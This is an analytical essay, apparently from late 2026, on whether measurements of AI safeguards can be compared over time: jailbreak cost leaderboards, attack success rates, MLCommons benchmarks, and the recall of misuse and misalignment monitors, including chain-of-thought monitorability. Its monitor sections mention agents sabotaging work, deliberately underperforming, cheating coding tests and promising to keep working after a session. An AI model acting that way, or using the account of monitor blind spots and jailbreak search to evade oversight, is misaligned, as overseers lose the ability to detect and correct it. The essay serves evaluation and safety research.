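R is the discount for near-duplicates. The team measures how much two candidates overlap by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either, after leaving out any that every candidate contains. R is 1 when the successful candidates have nothing in common. For n equally successful candidates with the same overlap ρ between every pair, the discount works out as:

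R = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Ten successes that overlap by half give R = 5.5, so the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high as for ten unrelated successes. Timm and colleagues argue that a group of similar successes is harder to find than the same number of scattered ones. But they assume the attacker picks candidates from the pool at random, and such an attacker would find one of ten variations on a single idea just as quickly as one of ten different ideas. Discounting overlapping successes makes more sense as a way to measure how many separate weaknesses the developer would have to fix.

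**Attempts per candidate** depends on how the attacker tests candidates. The attacker in the formula tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The survivors, a share s of the pool, get a full test of 103 attempts. That many attempts are needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one.

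Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the first check, 20 in 1,000 would pass everything, and R is 3. (These numbers are invented.) The attacker then tries 150 candidates at an average of 17.5 attempts each, for a total of 2,625 attempts costing about $131.

The estimate covers only the fees for using the model and assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. It leaves out the hours spent building the toolkit, the red-teamer's time, and the cost of replacing accounts that a company bans after seeing thousands of requests about weapons, all of which a real attacker would have to pay for. FAR.AI says the figures show how hard an attack is to find, which is different from a market price like those for software exploits.

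### One safeguard, several prices

Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for a less careful attacker, who skips the eight-request check and runs the full test of 103 attempts on every candidate. The cost is then about 5 to 11 times as high, even though the model and its safeguards are the same.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with quick check | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with quick check | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
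|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Hacking | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting the team tried, and both were cheaper than the two unbroken models. The ranking of domains by cost is less stable. Chemical weapons are Gemini's cheapest domain if the attacker uses the quick check, but only its third cheapest otherwise. For Grok, hacking is the most expensive of the four domains in which testers found a universal jailbreak, but it is the cheapest by FAR.AI's simpler average, at $24 per jailbreak. This could be because many of the successful hacking attacks were near-duplicates built from the same few parts.

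The size of the gap between models also depends on these choices. FAR.AI's headline is that the cost to break varies more than a hundredfold, and $14,200 is about 245 times $58. But the $58 is an average over many jailbreaks, while the $14,200 is a bound on the cost of finding the first. If we use the formula for both, the unbroken models cost at least 139 times as much to break as Grok's chemical safeguards for an attacker who uses the quick check, and at least 20 times as much for one who doesn't. For Gemini's hacking safeguards, the ratio without the check is only 2.3.

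Much of the estimated cost comes from measuring a jailbreak's success rate. When the team varied how precisely the attacker wants to know this rate, the full test ranged from 21 to 441 attempts, and the cost rose roughly in proportion. A real attacker with a dozen questions might skip the test and just ask them. The estimated cost falls when the team raises the success rate that a universal jailbreak must reach, partly because a higher rate takes fewer attempts to check. This is odd, because we would expect stricter jailbreaks to be rarer and so more expensive.

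The leaderboard is still useful for comparing models in July 2026, because FAR.AI applied the same assumptions to all of them. To show a trend, FAR.AI would have to assume the same attacker every year. If one edition assumed an attacker without the quick check and the next assumed one with it, Gemini's hacking safeguards would seem to have lost nine-tenths of their strength.

### Falling prices

Even with the same attacker, the estimated dollar cost of a jailbreak changes with the price of tokens. AI companies often charge less for the same ability a few months later. For example, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

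The table extends the invented example, in which an attacker needs 2,625 attempts at 5 cents each, by assuming that the price per attempt halves every year. It compares a safeguard that never changes with one where the number of attempts needed to break it doubles every year.

| Year | Price per attempt | Cost to break, unchanged safeguard | Cost to break, safeguard that doubles in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
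| 1 | 5 cents | $131 | $131 |
| 2 | 2.5 cents | $66 | $131 |
| 3 | 1.25 cents | $33 | $131 |

On a chart, the unchanged safeguard would seem to weaken by half every year, and the improving one would seem not to change. Conversely, a company that doubled its prices, or whose new model used twice as many tokens per reply, would double the cost of breaking its safeguard without making anything safer.

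Attackers really do pay less when prices fall, so estimates of how cheap misuse has become should use current prices. To measure whether safeguards have improved, researchers should count attempts or hold prices at their level in a base year, as economists do to correct for inflation. FAR.AI's formula makes either method easy in principle because price is a separate term, but the team would need to publish each model's price per attempt along with the total.

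### The ceiling at $14,200

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same figure in all five domains, and so do Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. These are censored results, like the bounties in which nobody won the prize.

The lower bound uses the same arithmetic as the one for hours, so it also grows with the amount of testing. If none of 1,000 random candidates succeeds, an attacker should expect to try at least about 330 before one works.

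The $14,200 bound is also less precise than it looks. The formula uses each model's own prices and token use, which are unlikely to be identical for models from four companies, so the shared figure looks like a common cap and not a separate estimate for each. Timm and colleagues also give the same bound for attackers who use the quick check and those who skip it. By their formula, an attacker who uses the check on a well-defended model would drop almost every candidate after eight attempts instead of 103. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who skips the check, the bound for the one who uses it should be nearer $1,100.

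A trend line based on this measure can't show improvement above the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two unbroken models, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. The results would look the same whether Anthropic and OpenAI made their safeguards ten times stronger between each model and its successor or didn't improve them at all. For now, the measure can track progress only at companies whose safeguards are weak.

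### Attacks that adapt

FAR.AI's attacks are fixed in advance. The team left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the target does, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

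The omission matters most for the best-defended models. Automated adaptive attacks have beaten strong defences that withstood fixed attacks. Human experts also adapt their attacks, as AISI's did against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an essay co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, acknowledges that even the most advanced models, including Sol, have had universal jailbreaks.

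The $14,200 bound applies only to someone who draws attacks at random from FAR.AI's pool. A capable attacker would have no reason to do that, so the bound is a poor guide to what experts would spend. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards in six hours, which is $3,000 of labour even at $500 an hour, while none of FAR.AI's attacks worked against the same model. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's test and AISI's experts already had years of experience.

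A fixed list of attacks helps in measuring a trend because the attacker doesn't improve from year to year, but the defenders learn the list. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses, and it plans to revise the attacks as techniques develop. If it keeps the old list, later models may score well because their developers have patched those attacks. If it switches to a new list, the old and new costs won't be comparable unless it tests some of the same models on both.

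### Why GPU hours are not a price

OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours for automated attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure measures how much computing OpenAI put into testing, not the cost of breaking the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) counts in hours of work by an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and converts time on other chips to match. If an A100 costs $1.50 an hour to rent, the testing would cost about $1 million, some 70 times FAR.AI's bound for the same model.

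This is what OpenAI chose to spend on testing, not what an attacker would have to spend. An attacker stops at the first jailbreak that works, while OpenAI kept searching with several methods to find as many weaknesses as it could before release. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak it found left the model's hacking ability almost intact, at 83.0% of benchmark tasks compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards running, the same jailbreak partly worked until OpenAI added further defences. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 700,000 hours had passed when it found this jailbreak, which would have helped to estimate an attacker's costs.

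OpenAI says it also used the jailbreaks from these searches to improve GPT-5.6's defences. The total hours therefore reflect how much testing went into the safeguard, which may well be related to its strength but doesn't measure it.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust, but plotting these hours as costs to break would also make its safeguards look much weaker than Sol's, because Astra's partial figure of 200,000 hours is smaller.

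GPU hours could still be a good unit for an automated attacker, since they don't fall when token prices do. OpenAI would have to run the same search program against each new model with its final safeguards in place, and report the GPU hours used to find the first universal jailbreak or, if there was none, the hours used before the search ended.

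## Do attack success rates on benchmarks form a consistent series?

Few safeguard tests report hours or dollars. Most report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a model to produce content it should block. Researchers have published these rates for chatbots since at least 2023, and automated tests can produce them easily, so they are much more common than any other measure. Drawing a trend line would be easy if the rates were comparable.

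### The number of tries

Despite the name, the rate is usually a share of requests and not of attempts. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, researchers often try each harmful request several times and count it as a success if any attempt works. More attempts then raise the rate even if the attack is no better. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance over K attempts is:

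P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 392.

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%, but they allowed 392 responses per request to their own method and only one to the rival. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings that Huang's method varied. The 89% score came mainly from collecting many varied responses and counting only the best.

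The number of tries also changes how large an improvement looks. In this invented example, a new model's safeguards fail one-tenth as often as the old model's:

| Attempts per request | Old model (fails 1% of the time) | New model (fails 0.1% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

On a chart of single attempts the improvement would be almost invisible, while at 100 attempts it would look dramatic.

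If every paper reported its number of attempts, readers could try to convert the results to a common basis, but the conversion works only when all requests are equally hard. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of answering any harmful request on each try, and another always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the rest. Both score 1% on a single try. With 100 tries per request, the first scores 63% and the second still scores 1%.

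Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much results from the two kinds of test can differ. They sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to a small version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. None succeeded on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times, one automated grader found a harmful answer to half of the requests, and two others put the share at 80% and 100%. One of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put it at about 42%. The choice of grader mattered even more elsewhere in the study, where one family of attacks had an average success rate of 96.0% with one grader and 2.7% with another.

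### Pairing plain and attacked requests

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared AI benchmarks, has tried to settle these choices in advance. It published the first full results of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent each model 264 harmful requests in plain form, then sent the same requests again after rewriting them with jailbreak attacks. An automated judge marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The headline measure is the difference between the two conditions:

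resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack

The pairing matters because models sometimes answer harmful requests without any jailbreak, and an ordinary attack success rate would count those answers as successes for the attack.

The team chose eight open-weight models by a published rule, based mainly on their download counts. It used 24 requests in each of eleven categories of harm. It built twelve attacks from published research and other existing sources, but scored only eleven because of a problem with the judge.

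Across all models and attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The increase was largest on topics that models normally refuse most reliably. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, from 3.65% to 17.85%.

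The average depends heavily on the mix of attacks. The two most effective categories of attack produced unsafe answers 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, while four others did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. With only the two strongest categories, the gap would have been about 23 points, and with any one of those four alone, it would have been between 1 and 4. Adding weak attacks to a benchmark therefore makes models look safer, even though a determined attacker would still use whatever works best.

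Some of the detailed results also rest on very few answers. Eight models each answered 24 plain requests about violent crime, so the 1.56% is three unsafe answers out of 192, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 4.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a general warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by category because they can't yet attach proper margins of error.

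A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. MLCommons gives the example of a model that is safe 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack, a gap of 20 points. A model that is safe 65% of the time normally and 60% under attack would have a gap of only 5 points, but it would be just as unsafe under attack and less safe the rest of the time. The gap could therefore shrink over time because models had got worse at refusing plain harmful requests. Plotting the unsafe rate under attack beside the gap would reveal this.

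### Models that did better under attack

Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, so their resilience gaps were negative. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average was 7.57, which implies that the five larger models averaged roughly zero. The choice of models may partly explain this difference, because one of the smaller models was also used to help generate one attack and select the settings for other attacks, which may have inflated its gap.

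Maple and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the negative gaps but can't yet tell which is right. The models may have recognised the style of a known jailbreak and refused the request regardless of what it contained. They may have failed to understand the rewritten request and given a harmless answer. Or the judge may have failed to understand a disguised answer and marked it as safe.

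These explanations have different consequences for a trend. A model that recognises known jailbreaks has real protection against them, though perhaps not against new ones. If an attack fails only because it confuses the model, it may work on a successor that is better at following complicated instructions, even though nobody has weakened the safeguards. If the judge is at fault, the benchmark overstates the model's safety.

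The judge certainly makes mistakes, but it is hard to know how many. On a set of 859 answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how such errors affect the result:

reported unsafe rate = (share of unsafe answers caught × true unsafe rate) + (false positive rate × true safe rate)

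A judge with a false positive rate of 37.9% would label 37.9% of answers unsafe even if all of them were safe. This judge labelled only 18.65% unsafe under attack, so the error rate from the labelled set can't apply to the whole benchmark. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than most. The judge's true error rate on the benchmark is unknown, and if it differs between plain and attacked requests, the reported gap between their unsafe rates is wrong too.

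### Can the MLCommons scores be joined?

MLCommons had published a set of scores a year earlier, in Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*. The table leaves out that version's smaller test of models that accept images.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | October 2026 |
| Models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
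| Plain requests | 1,200 in 12 categories | 264 in 11 categories |
| Judge | One model | Several models |
| Unsafe answers, plain requests | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe answers under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

If we joined the two gaps, we would conclude that models' vulnerability to jailbreaks was halving about every nine months. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

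The change of models alone could explain the drop. The average gap for the small models in version 1.0, about 21 points, is close to the overall gap in version 0.5. A handful of large models with gaps near or below zero pulled the version 1.0 average down. Goel and colleagues kept their models anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether any model appears in both versions and compare its two scores.

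The requests aren't equivalent either. Version 0.5 used a public demonstration set. For version 1.0, the team tested a pool of about 12,000 requests on twelve models and favoured requests that most of the models handled safely but at least two did not. This selection probably explains part of the fall in unsafe answers to plain requests.

Version 0.7 came between the two and contained no scores. It was set out in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* by Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), who classified attacks by how they work so that later versions could sample them systematically. They held back results because they didn't know how the judge's reliability varied between kinds of attack. They also warned that an apparent gain in robustness may come from a change in the attacks tested. The next release, version 1.1, will have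 new requests, a redesigned judge, more attacks and a different way of choosing models. Its score won't continue the series from 7.57 unless MLCommons runs some of the same models under both versions.

Even with the same models, attacks and judge, the test conditions would have to match. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The new instructions gave the model a personality and had nothing to do with safety. In one case the attack success rate rose from 2% to 58%, and in another it fell from 54% to as little as 2%. These were older, small open models, so the effect may be weaker in current ones. A series would still need to use one fixed system prompt or test several.

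The MLCommons benchmark also sends only one message per conversation, and such tests are a poor guide to how models handle longer ones. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells security products, found that the attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% over several turns for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some models resisted attacks better in longer conversations, so no standard correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

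### Developers' before-and-after figures

A developer can avoid many of these problems by running the same tests on an old model and its replacement. For example, OpenAI's refusal rates of 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra appear to come from one set of cyber jailbreak tests. This is a better way to measure change than comparing MLCommons's two versions. The improvement is also large enough that it is unlikely to come entirely from chance or small differences in the setup.

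However, outsiders can't check much of it, because OpenAI announced the percentages without publishing the requests, the number of attempts at each one, how it defined a refusal, or a margin of error. The number of attempts could change what the result means. If 8.5% is the chance that Astra fails to refuse on any one try, and tries are independent, an attacker with ten tries would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time and Sol's more than 99% of the time. If 8.5% is instead the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds, Astra's refusals are much stronger than that.

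The source of the jailbreaks also affects the comparison. OpenAI retests new models on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. If testers had picked many of them because they worked on Sol, then Sol was bound to score badly, and OpenAI had time to prepare Astra for them. The two percentages could then reflect good patching against known attacks more than resistance to unfamiliar ones. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the gain also held in longer sessions, but gave no figures.

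Adding GPT-6.2 Astra to the comparison would require its score on the same tests, run in the same way. A score for Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic's own tests could not be added to the series, because Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own attacks and definitions of success. An outside tester such as Gray Swan, whose public tracker includes GPT-6.2 Astra, can at least run the same tests on several companies' models.

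OpenAI's test may also soon be too easy to measure further progress. Astra already refuses 91.5% of the requests, so a few more improvements of the same size would bring the score close to 100%. OpenAI would then need harder attacks, and scores on those would start a new series.

### Fixed attacks or fresh ones

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran old jailbreaks and also attacked the model with its newest automated attackers. A benchmark that uses either method has the same problem as FAR.AI's leaderboard, because developers learn to block a fixed list of attacks, and results from a new list can't be compared with earlier ones.

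Suppose a benchmark has 100 attacks and 40 of them work on this year's model. The developer studies those 40 and blocks 30. Next year, the success rate is 10% on the original attacks but still 40% on 100 newly invented ones. The model would appear four times as hard to jailbreak if the benchmark kept its original attacks, but no harder if it replaced them with the new ones.

The best-known early benchmarks were mostly open and fixed. HarmBench (2024) gave researchers a standard way to compare automated attacks and models' refusals. JailbreakBench (2024) used a fixed set of harmful requests and published the attacks and settings. StrongREJECT (2024) improved the scoring by checking whether an answer was specific and convincing, since a model can avoid refusing and still say nothing useful. Openness made this work easier to reproduce, but Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train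 models on public prompts and tune them to satisfy a public judge. They cite a review, BenchRisk, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

Newer benchmarks are designed to last longer. Jailbreak Distillation generates fresh prompts so that models can't simply learn the old ones, SORRY-Bench restricts access to its data and releases it in numbered versions, and MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. Older benchmarks are still in use, though. Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's scoring criteria in October 2026.

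Secrecy solves only part of the problem, because MLCommons takes its attacks from existing sources, and a developer can defend against the same techniques without seeing the exact prompts. For version 0.5, Goel and colleagues also described the attacks privately to the owners of the models they tested, which is responsible but makes those attacks less useful for measuring later progress. Secrecy also means that readers have to rely on MLCommons, or the reviewers it admits, to judge whether the attacks in one version are as strong as those in the next.

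A falling success rate on a fixed set of attacks is evidence of better protection against unskilled attackers, who far outnumber experts, even if the attacks are stale. Most people who try to misuse a model will probably copy a jailbreak rather than invent one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a person could find the building blocks of some of FAR.AI's successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a simple search. A developer that blocks those attacks stops the people who depend on them, even if an expert could still get through.

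But unskilled attackers don't keep using the same jailbreaks. Someone who searches a forum in 2026 finds that year's attacks, including some that only a specialist could have devised two years earlier. A fixed set of attacks from 2024 therefore measures protection against a novice using a two-year-old list. To track protection against novices over time, testers would have to update the attacks using a fixed rule, for example by testing whatever a person can find in fifteen minutes each year. This success rate would rise whenever better jailbreaks became public, even if the models stayed the same, so it would track the public's exposure to unskilled misuse rather than the strength of the safeguards.

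## Can the recall of monitors be compared from one year to the next?

Testers usually score a monitor by its recall, the share of harmful cases that it flags. Like an attack success rate, recall depends on the test as well as on the safeguard. Whoever runs a monitor can also raise its recall by letting it flag more harmless activity. A company could therefore report higher recall next year without having improved its monitor.

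### Catches and false alarms

A typical monitor gives each case a score, such as an estimated probability of harm, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Three measures describe the results:

recall = harmful cases flagged / all harmful cases

false positive rate = harmless cases flagged / all harmless cases

precision = harmful cases flagged / all cases flagged

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. A monitor that flagged everything would have 100% recall and be useless. So a recall figure means little unless we also know the threshold, or at least the false positive rate.

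Because harmful conversations are rare, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of one million conversations are harmful, and a company's monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The monitor would catch 90 harmful conversations but also flag about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 1.8%, and staff would read about 56 false alarms for every real case. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, the same monitor would have a precision above 99%.

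Precision also changes when users' behavior changes, even if the monitor stays the same. If the number of harmful conversations doubled to 200, precision would rise to about 3.5%. Recall doesn't depend on how common harm is, so it is the better candidate for tracking over time.

Recall is hard to measure on live traffic. The 10 missed conversations in the example are scattered among about 995,000 that the monitor didn't flag, so staff would have to read roughly 100,000 of those to expect to find one. Companies instead build test sets of cases they already know to be harmful, and the recall they report depends on which cases they choose.

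### One monitor, several recalls

OpenAI published several recall figures for a single monitor when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The monitor checks coding work inside the company for misalignment, meaning that an AI agent acts against the wishes of its users or developers. It rates each transcript from 0 to 4 for severity, and people mainly review those rated 3 or 4.

| Test cases | Recall, alert at severity 3 or above | Recall, alert at severity 2 or above |
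|---|---|---|
| 21 real transcripts that staff rated severity 3 | 97.6% | not given |
| 63 real transcripts on the borderline of severity 3 | 69% | 98.2% |
| Severity 3 cases of a kind left out of the monitor's instructions | under 50% | 95% |

The last row is meant to estimate how well the monitor would catch new kinds of misbehaviour. For each case, the team removed the description of that kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. On two artificial sabotage tests, the same monitor had a recall of 100.0% and 99.1%. A chart of recall over time could therefore show almost any value from below 50% to 100% for April 2026, depending on which result is used.

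Alerting at severity 2 looks much better in this table, but it would create far more work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and rating the results on a similar scale. The monitor rated 34 tasks at severity 3 or above and about 7,400 at severity 1 or 2.

The 97.6% is also uncertain because it comes from only 21 transcripts, each rated ten times. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, its true recall could still be as low as about 87%, using the same 5% convention as for bounties in which nobody finds a break.

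The mix of cases matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. On a test set that is 90% easy and 10% hard, its recall is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

The same monitor scores 72.5% on a set that is half easy and half hard. OpenAI's real figures also depend on the mix of cases. Its 21 clear cases and 63 borderline ones together give a recall of about 76% at severity 3, but with 63 clear cases and 21 borderline ones it would have been about 90%.

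Recall can even fall because a model behaves better. Suppose an AI agent misbehaves 100 times a month, 90 times in ways that are easy to spot and 10 in ways that are hard to spot. The monitor misses 9.5 cases on average. The developer then trains away 80 of the easy cases, leaving 10 of each kind. Recall drops from 90.5% to 72.5%, even though the monitor now misses only 5.5 cases on average.

One of the tests OpenAI ran with GPT-5.6 Sol checks whether a monitor can spot a model promising to keep working after the conversation ends, which it cannot do. Sol made such promises much less often than GPT-5.5, so each data point was based on only two to five cases, and those were unusually hard to detect. The monitor's score fell, but OpenAI calls the apparent decline highly uncertain.

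AISI found in November 2026 that when the harmful cases in a test of a monitor are staged attacks, the choice of attacks can make the evaluation misleading.

### Misuse monitors in system cards

OpenAI's misuse monitors use two tiers to check customers' conversations for dangerous help with biology, chemistry or hacking. A fast classifier flags conversations on sensitive topics, then a slower model reasons about those and blocks the harmful ones. Both tiers have to flag a harmful case for the system to catch it, so if the first flags 95% of harmful cases and the second flags 90% of those, the whole system's recall is 85.5%. A recall figure for one tier therefore can't be compared with a figure for the whole system.

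OpenAI published figures for the whole system with GPT-5.6 in July 2026:

| Domain | Recall on users' requests | Recall on the model's answers | Overall recall | Alert threshold | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | Not given | Borderline real cases, past investigations, synthetic examples |
| Hacking | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | Not given | Same kinds of case |

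OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate or the number of test cases alongside these figures. The two domains' scores can't be compared with each other either, because biology's higher score may reflect a better monitor or easier test cases.

The figures do show that multiplying the miss rates of monitoring layers can make a layered system look much stronger than it is. This assumes that the overall figure counts a case as caught if the monitor flags either the request or the answer. In hacking, checking requests missed 25.1% of cases and checking answers missed 20.2%. If these misses were unrelated, only about 5% of cases would get past both checks, but 19.4% did. Checking requests as well as answers therefore raised recall by less than one percentage point. In biology the misses overlapped less, but 5.2% of cases still got past both checks, compared with the 1.3% expected if the misses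 were unrelated.

For Astra, released two months later, OpenAI describes the test set in the same words. In both system cards, it calls the performance of the second tier's reasoning model "comparable" to that of GPT-5.5's, which would mean that tier has stayed roughly level over three releases. But OpenAI doesn't give a figure for the comparison or say whether it used the same test cases each time. Some of the cases come from real traffic and from the company's own investigations, so a test set assembled in September could easily be harder than one assembled in July.

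Other parts of the system also changed. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. It also took what it calls a more conservative approach, and reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, at some inconvenience to ordinary users. Better detection may explain part of that increase, but a lower threshold for blocking would also increase the amount blocked. No two of these published recall figures for misuse monitors can therefore be compared over time.

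The closest thing to a comparable pair of results comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It tested how often each model's safeguards refused requests they should refuse, and how often they allowed benign ones. The results, which OpenAI reports in the Astra card, cover all the safeguards together, including the model's own refusals, not just the monitor.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
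|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (recall) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests refused (false positive rate) | 1% | 4.7% |

Astra's safeguards refused many more harmful requests, but also nearly five times as many benign ones. To see whether this is more than a change of threshold, we can borrow a standard model from signal detection theory. It assumes that every request gets a risk score, and that the scores of harmful and benign requests form two bell curves of equal width. The further apart the curves are, the better the safeguard can tell the two kinds of request apart, wherever the threshold is set. The distance between them is:

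d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. The distance is about 2.7 for Sol and 2.6 for Astra, which is no real difference because Sol's 1% is rounded. Under this model, Sol's safeguards would have refused about 86% of the harmful requests if OpenAI had made them strict enough to refuse 4.7% of the benign ones. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the distance does not measure resistance to jailbreaks. But on this test, greater strictness alone could explain the rise in recall from 66.2% to 82.9%.

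### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This can show a monitor things that the model's actions don't. For example, a model's poor answers on a test may not show whether it did its best or underperformed on purpose, but its reasoning might.

A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what the model did, and especially whether it misbehaved. Researchers at OpenAI proposed a way to measure it in December 2025, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. A model performs a task, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare its answer with the truth. OpenAI describes three kinds of test:

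- In an **intervention** test, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint to the question, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the model's answer.
- A **process** test uses a task with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an **outcome** test, the researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

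They repeat the tests with monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. The score is called g-mean² and combines both kinds of mistake:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.81.

This is a better measure to track than recall alone, but it treats the two kinds of mistake as equally important, which they aren't when harm is rare. At 90% recall, raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 5% lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.86. That same change would raise false alarms from 5,000 to 50,000 in the example with a million conversations. The score can also rise when only the threshold has changed. On SecureBio's results, the score is 0.66 for Sol and 0.79 for Astra, a clear improvement, while the bell-curve measure shows none.

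OpenAI has reported monitorability for three releases in 2026, and changed the test each time:

| Model | Monitor | Change to the tests | Monitorability from reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5 Thinking | Two dropped | Comparable to earlier GPT-5 models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5 Thinking | Three added | Similar to GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | One revised and reported separately | Lower than GPT-5.6 Sol |

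As with the two versions of the MLCommons benchmark, scores from different rows can't be joined into one series. But within each of the last two rows, OpenAI ran the old and new models through the same tests with the same monitor. These comparisons support a rough history in which monitorability stayed about level until July and then fell, but they can't be used to measure the fall on the scale of the earlier scores.

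### A worse monitor, or a model that is harder to read?

A monitor can miss misbehaviour because it overlooked evidence in the reasoning or because the evidence was never there. A better monitor would fix the first problem but not the second.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 on medical questions, one monitoring error was mainly the monitor's fault, and another arose because the model's reasoning didn't reflect what had influenced its answer. In the first test, the monitor kept treating an answer the model had only considered as the one it had chosen, even when the reasoning seemed to reject it. In the second, the model became more likely to give a diagnosis when the patient had suggested it. The reasoning was wary of the suggestion and didn't cite it as evidence, so the monitor reasonably concluded that the suggestion had made no difference.

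Most of Astra's decline is of the second kind. OpenAI attributes it mainly to Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length, the gap between Astra and Sol mostly disappears in three of the tests but remains in two others, including the one with the patient's diagnosis. The monitor also contributed to the decline. In a test about cheating on impossible coding tasks, OpenAI attributes Astra's lower score on short chains of thought mostly to the monitor's threshold for separating suspicious from innocent reasoning.

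The apparent size of the decline depends on what OpenAI holds constant. At the same reasoning setting, Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower on almost every test. The gap is smaller when the two models write the same amount. Comparing them at equal length helps researchers understand the cause, but customers choose a setting rather than a length, so comparing them at equal settings is closer to the conditions in which monitors are used.

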